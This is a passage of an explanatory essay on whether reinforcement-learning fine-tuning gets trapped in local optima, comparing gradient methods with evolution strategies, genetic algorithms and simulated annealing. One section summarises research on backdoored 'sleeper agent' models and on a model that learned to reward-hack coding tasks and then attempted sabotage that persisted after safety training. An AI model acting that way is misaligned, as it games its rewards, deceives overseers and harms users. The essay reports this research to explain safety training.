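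The theorem assumes that each training step keeps only the correct samples and fits the policy fully to them. Ordinary gradient steps can produce a different policy. With one softmax score per answer, the exact gradient raises A's score faster than B's because A is more common. By the time this policy is right 99% of the time, B makes up only about 1.5% of its correct answers. The policy is still fairly close to the base model, but it has lost most of its variety.

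Chen and colleagues describe this sharpening, which may explain how a model can lose coverage while staying close to its starting point. If B uses a method that is rare on this problem but essential on another, and the same weights control its use on both, suppressing it here could leave the model unable to solve the other problem. Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty on divergence from the base model gave similar pass@1 but much lower pass@128, so staying closer to it doesn't necessarily preserve coverage.

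### Why staying close does not prove a local optimum

In the example with answers A and B, every policy that always succeeds is a global optimum, including the one closest to the base model. A short distance between the starting and final policies therefore does not show whether a better policy exists.

A penalty for moving away from the base model can also keep a policy close to it. Many methods maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and others earn 0, the best policy for this objective multiplies the base model's probability of each correct answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 tries and β = 0.2, the multiplier is 148, and the best policy succeeds only 13% of the time. A search that ends there has found the global optimum of this objective.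 With β = 0.05, the best policy would succeed almost every time.

Short training and poor exploration also keep a language model close to its inherited behaviour, even without a penalty for moving away from it. Each update changes the probabilities a little, and only for answers that appear in the samples.

Some direct evidence also suggests that these runs did not end at stationary points. When a model answers a problem correctly only some of the time, shifting probability from wrong answers to right ones would raise the expected reward, so the gradient can't be zero for a policy that is free to make that shift. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, retrained models had a pass@1 more than 40 percentage points below their base models' pass@256, under all six algorithms tested. So on many problems the base model could find a right answer that the retrained model gave only some of the time.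 Either training was still making slow progress, or improvements on different problems cancelled out in the shared weights. Only the second would be a local optimum, and none of these experiments measured the exact gradient to determine which was happening.

### Removing unwanted behaviour

Developers also use reinforcement learning to remove harmful behaviour. If a model misbehaves in all eight of its answers to a prompt, the answers may all receive the same low reward, and the GRPO gradient is then zero. If it misbehaves only in situations that training never includes, the reward can't penalise the behaviour. Training might still remove it, because updates from other situations change the same weights, but a search that tends to stay close to its starting policy could just as well leave it in place.

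In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well except when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The hidden behaviour survived later safety training, including reinforcement learning. This was an early demonstration that such behaviour could persist, but it did not show that ordinary training would produce it, because the researchers had planted it themselves.

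In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real programming environments where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as attempting sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but misbehaviour persisted in *agentic* tasks, where the model carries out a series of actions with software tools.

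Poor coverage explains this result better than a local optimum does. Chat prompts contain few of the situations in which an agent could commit sabotage, so the training had little direct effect on what the model did in such situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a more diverse set of safety-training prompts was effective. If the original weights had been at a local optimum for behaviour in both settings, adding agentic prompts to the training would not have helped. But the more diverse prompts also changed the objective, so we can't tell from their success whether the narrower training had reached a local optimum.

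## Whether searches that do not follow the policy gradient do better

A search can escape a local optimum if it tries distant weights or sometimes accepts worse ones, instead of taking only small uphill steps. Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing all work this way. They run a policy and record its score, without computing a gradient through the network.

### Evolution strategies climb a smoothed return

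An *evolution strategy* keeps one set of weights θ and repeats these steps:

1. Make P copies of the policy and add random noise σε to the weights of each, where every entry of ε comes from a standard bell curve.
2. Run each copy for a few episodes and average its returns.
3. Rescale the scores so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Multiply each copy's ε by its rescaled score, average the results, and move θ a short way in that direction.

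Apart from the rescaling, this direction is on average the gradient of

J_σ(θ) = E[ J(θ + σε) ]

The search therefore climbs the average return of the policies around θ, which is smoother than the return itself. Suppose the return from a single weight w is w + 0.5·cos(2πw), a steady slope with a ripple. Ordinary gradient ascent stops at a local optimum near the next whole number. Averaging over noisy weights flattens the ripple, just as averaging over random actions does. Once σ exceeds about 0.24, the ripple is too shallow to stop the search.

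Too much noise is also harmful. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (October 2026), Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on an artificial rippled landscape with two alternating tasks and one peak that was good for both. With noise of σ = 0.2, the search stopped at a local optimum if the ripples were deep. With σ = 0.4, it found the shared peak and stayed there. With σ = 0.8, only 4 of 24 runs ended there, because averaging over such a wide region merged the shared peak with its neighbours.

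Each copy keeps its weights for a whole episode, which helps with traps like the one in the two-state problem. Suppose a policy there always goes right if its single weight w is positive and left otherwise. At w = −1, with noise of standard deviation σ = 1, about 16% of the copies always go right, at a cost of 1.2 instead of 5.4. The average cost falls steadily as w rises, so the trap is gone. DeWeese and Qu's k-step gradient removed it in a similar way, by making the agent stick to its choices. With σ = 0.1, however, a copy would need noise of ten standard deviations to go right, so in practice the search would have no slope to follow.

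### Genetic algorithms and novelty search

A *genetic algorithm* keeps an archive of networks. In each generation, it copies randomly chosen members, adds noise to the copies, scores old and new networks on the current task, and keeps the best. It does no averaging, so one good copy is enough to change the direction of the search.

For example, let the return be 1 for weights within 0.5 of zero, 2 for weights between 2.5 and 3.5, and 0 elsewhere. An evolution strategy with σ = 1 that starts at zero settles at about 0.13. Moving further would lose more return from copies that leave the lower plateau than it would gain from copies that reach the higher one. A genetic algorithm that makes 256 copies of a network at zero has a 78% chance of placing at least one on the higher plateau in the first generation. If one lands there, the algorithm keeps it, and its descendants then replace the rest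 of the archive.

Lucky copies become rarer as more weights affect the return. In another artificial landscape, Nisioti and colleagues used 128 weights and varied how many of them mattered. With shallow ripples, the genetic algorithm found the shared peak in all 24 runs when up to 16 weights mattered, and in none when 32 or more did. The evolution strategy succeeded in every run even when all 128 mattered, because it combines small pieces of information from all its copies. With the deepest ripples, the evolution strategy also failed in every run when 64 or more weights mattered.

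*Novelty search* changes which policies survive. In the version that Nisioti and colleagues used, a separate network turns what each policy observes during an episode into six numbers that summarise its behaviour. The search finds the three most similar policies among those that score at least as well, and ranks the policy by its average distance from them. A weak policy can therefore survive if no better one behaves like it.

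One experiment compared novelty search with a plain genetic algorithm on DeepSea, a 12 × 12 grid where the agent earns a reward only by choosing correctly at all 12 steps. Each new task changes which action moves the agent right in each cell. The best policy in the population found the new solution after 57% of the changes with novelty search, compared with 11% for the plain genetic algorithm. Random actions would succeed about once in 4,096 episodes, or around 75 times in the episodes allowed for each task, so both populations probably explored less widely than random behaviour would. Novelty search is also less reliable. Its population contains policies that solve different tasks, and it forgets more.

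### Learning twenty tasks in a row

In their main comparison, Nisioti and colleagues trained policies on 20 tasks in a row, with no signal to any method when the task changed. Some changes added a constant error to the observations, and others altered the physics, loaded a new puzzle or reversed the actions. In 13 of the 18 settings, two tasks alternated, and in the other five, the sequence contained ten or 20 different tasks. The networks had between a few hundred and 1.1 million weights. The gradient methods were PPO, three variants designed to prevent loss of plasticity, and a version that trains several PPO policies side by side. Within each setting, all methods had the same number of time steps.

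The researchers scored each method by its return on each task right after training on it, minus the return it later lost on that task. They counted a win only if the best method was significantly better than every method of the other kind. Evolution strategies won in 8 of 18 settings, and no gradient method won in any. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in 10 settings but forgot more than evolution strategies in all 18.

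This is good evidence that evolution can retrain small policies well, but it doesn't show that local optima limited PPO's performance. One reason is that PPO's settings were far from ideal for changing tasks. In a follow-up test with observation errors, learning was scored so that an untrained network got 0 and the best method in the test got 1. Cutting PPO's updates to an eighth raised its score from 0.61 to 1.00 on Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum must swing upwards, and from 0.60 to 0.88 on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. Fewer updates did not prevent forgetting, though. On a pole-balancing task with alternating action orders, this version of PPO kept none of its earlier performance, while the evolution strategy kept 46%.

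Gradient methods also reached higher returns on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, even when the task never changed. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that good policies there need finely tuned weights. Gradient steps can climb a narrow peak in the return, but an evolution strategy can miss it because it averages returns over nearby weights.

When the actions were reversed on Acrobot and MountainCar, the evolution strategy learned one order and then stopped learning. A MountainCar policy that never reaches the flag always gets the same score, −500. If every copy fails, all the rescaled scores are zero and θ doesn't change, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group of equally wrong answers. The researchers attribute the failure to this lack of variation, but they report in their appendix that the variation in scores rose at every change of task, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.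 Changing the amount of noise did not help, and only the genetic algorithm fully learned both orders.

The better retraining method depends on what was wrong with the old policy. If the policy was mostly good, it is useful to forget little of it. If the old behaviour was itself the fault, the search should abandon it, so the genetic algorithm's ability to learn the reversed task matters more.

### Neighbourhood width

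To explain the differences in forgetting, Nisioti and colleagues measured how far they could move a policy's weights before the policy stopped solving its task. They took the weights at the end of a task and added random noise to each group of weights, scaled to a fraction ε of that group's length. They tested 64 noisy copies at each of eight values of ε, from 0.001 to 3. They counted a copy as still solving the task if its score was at least halfway from an untrained network's score to the best method's score. The *neighbourhood width* is the value of ε at which half the copies fail.

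In the median setting, the evolution strategy's width was 3.9 times PPO's. This makes sense because an evolution strategy can only score well if most of its noisy copies do. Random noise might have been an unfair test for PPO, which moves along gradients, so the researchers also moved each policy along the path its training took next. PPO's policies failed just as early on that path as in random directions.

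A wide neighbourhood reduces forgetting only if it also contains solutions to the next task. The researchers therefore measured the share of copies at ε = 0.1 that solved both the current and the next task. Across methods and settings, this share had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the balance between learning and forgetting.

The correlation is partly built in, because if most policies near the current one solve both tasks, the current one probably does too and has little left to learn or forget. The measurements also don't explain every advantage of evolution. Nisioti and colleagues report that both evolutionary methods learned better than the gradient methods on Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles for which the policies used the million-weight network. But the width they measured there, using the return, was about the same for the evolution strategy as for PPO, and smaller for the genetic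 algorithm.

### Simulated annealing behind a barrier

*Simulated annealing* keeps one candidate policy and a *temperature*, τ. At each step, it adds random noise to the candidate's weights and scores the result. It always accepts a new candidate that scores at least as well, and accepts one that scores worse by d with probability e^(−d/τ). Then it lowers the temperature. At τ = 1, the search accepts a drop of 0.5 in score about 61% of the time, but at τ = 0.1 it does so less than 1% of the time. It can therefore cross a valley between two peaks early on, before it starts to behave almost like ordinary hill climbing.

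Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, adapted this method to repair unsafe controllers. They were concerned that fixing a controller's behaviour from some starting states can break it from others. One of their controllers steered an underwater vehicle, which had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. They divided the starting positions and headings into 2,000 regions. A verifier proved the original controller safe in 141 regions, and simulations from 100 starting states per region found failures in 896 regions.

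The search works on one failing region at a time. Its score is the average safety margin in that region plus the average logarithm of the margin in the protected regions. The logarithm falls steeply as a margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier against making the protected regions unsafe. Annealing can still accept a worse score, so a separate check rejects any candidate policy that fails when started from a protected sample. Once a region has no failing samples, it becomes protected too.

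(The acceptance formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign and would accept every worse candidate that passes the check. This is probably a misprint.)

Annealing with protection for verified regions repaired 730 of the vehicle's 896 failing regions (81%), and every region that had passed verification still passed. Without protection, it repaired the same number but broke nine verified regions. On MountainCar, annealing with protection repaired 123 of 523 failing regions (24%). Without protection, it repaired 189 but broke 29 verified regions.

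These were early results on very small networks, and "repaired" meant only that all 100 sampled starts in a region succeeded, which puts its failure rate below about 3% at 95% confidence. After the repair, the verifier could certify only 173 of the vehicle's 2,000 regions. The MountainCar counts imply that ten regions with no failures before the repair had some afterwards. The search did not protect those regions because the verifier had not certified them.

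Lu and colleagues tried gradient ascent on the same score with three step sizes, but it never found an acceptable controller because every attempt made at least one protected start fail. They conclude that it could not escape a local optimum. At a local optimum, however, the gradient would be close to zero and the weights would barely move, so the protected starts would stay safe. The failures suggest instead that the steps were too long or the gradient was inaccurate. The gradient came from a smoothed version of the safety margin, which may have differed from the real one.

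### The dispute over language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of weights. Until recently, most researchers believed the method could not train models that large. The paper claimed better results than established reinforcement learning implementations, using only 30 noisy copies of the model per update.

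With so few copies, nearly all of each update is noise. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient is typically about √(30/1.5 billion), or 0.00014. The method can still work if moving the weights in most directions hardly changes the return on the new task. The random part of the update then does little harm to that task, though it may still harm other skills.

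Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found evidence of such harm. They first compared the evolution strategy with GRPO on four reasoning tasks, using two models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights. In seven of the eight comparisons, the two methods' accuracy differed by about four percentage points or less, and GRPO usually did better. In the eighth, the smaller model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown was 15.2% with the evolution strategy and 37.6% with GRPO.

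They then tracked an older skill, choosing plausible endings for short passages, while the larger model trained on the Countdown puzzle. With the evolution strategy, the model had almost finished learning the puzzle after 200 updates, but the older skill kept getting worse and eventually fell about 10% below its best level. Stopping at 200 updates would have avoided part of this loss. With GRPO, the older skill stayed stable. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. This fits the idea that random movement accumulates, but the test covers only one model and one older skill.

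Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, reached a more favourable conclusion in August 2026. They belong to the same research group as Qiu and tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics. Reinforcement learning usually did better with one attempt per problem, but the evolution strategy caught up at about two attempts and then stayed ahead. The base models never overtook it. For one model with 7 billion weights, they counted the problems that each method gained or lost relative to the base model:

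| Test | Gained, evolution strategy | Gained, reinforcement learning | Lost, evolution strategy | Lost, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

For this model and the larger ones, Hayes and colleagues trained the evolution strategy models themselves but compared them with published reinforcement learning models that other groups had trained, so differences in training choices could account for some of the gap. In their tests on models with up to 8 billion weights, they trained both versions, and the evolution strategy also had broader coverage.

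The two findings on forgetting are compatible because Hayes and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, while Abdi and colleagues tested an unrelated skill. A model could keep many ways of solving equations and still get worse at completing passages.

Neither study shows that reinforcement learning stopped at a poor local optimum. Reinforcement learning optimizes the average success of single attempts, and it usually matched or beat the evolution strategy on that measure. The evolution strategy's broader coverage more likely comes from its different objective, which rewards weights that still succeed when noise is added to them.

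### The cost in samples, and what remains unproved

An evolution strategy needs many episodes for each update to the weights. In most of the tests by Nisioti and colleagues, one update took 512 copies of the policy with three episodes each, or 1,536 episodes. On HalfCheetah, that allowed only 16 updates per task. In most of the HalfCheetah settings, PPO used the same number of time steps to collect 2,400 batches and made several passes over each.

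Simulated annealing can take just as much computation. For the underwater vehicle, every candidate policy had to pass tests from 14,100 protected starting states. The first 100 candidates needed at least 1.4 million simulated runs, and the number per candidate grew as the search repaired more regions. This is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a real vehicle, especially since many candidates would be unsafe.

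The comparison is closer for language models. Abdi and colleagues gave both methods the same number of sampled answers per update. The two methods reached their best accuracy after a similar number of updates on every task except Countdown. The evolution strategy also needs less memory, because it doesn't store the intermediate results needed to compute a gradient.

However, no amount of sampling can prove that a search has found the best policy. Even if the search has scored a million settings of the weights, another return function always exists that gives the same scores at those settings but has a higher peak between them. A known limit on how quickly the return can change would rule out very narrow peaks, but checking for wider ones soon becomes impossible as the number of weights grows. Trying just ten values for each weight of the smallest network in Nisioti and colleagues' comparison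 would take 10³⁷¹ tests.

Hajek proved in 1988 that, for a finite set of candidates, the probability that simulated annealing is at a global optimum approaches 1 if the temperature falls slowly enough. One suitable schedule sets the temperature to c/ln t after t steps, for a large enough constant c, so lowering it to c/100 would take about 10⁴³ steps. Lu and colleagues instead reduced the temperature by 5% after each candidate, which is much too fast for the theorem to apply. Even with the slow schedule, there is no way to tell from the search when it has reached the optimum.

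Proving that a controller is optimal requires knowledge of the problem. In Lu and colleagues' version of MountainCar, for example, the score is the greatest distance the car gets beyond the goal, and the track ends 0.15 units past the goal, so a controller that scores 0.15 from some starting state can't do better from that state.
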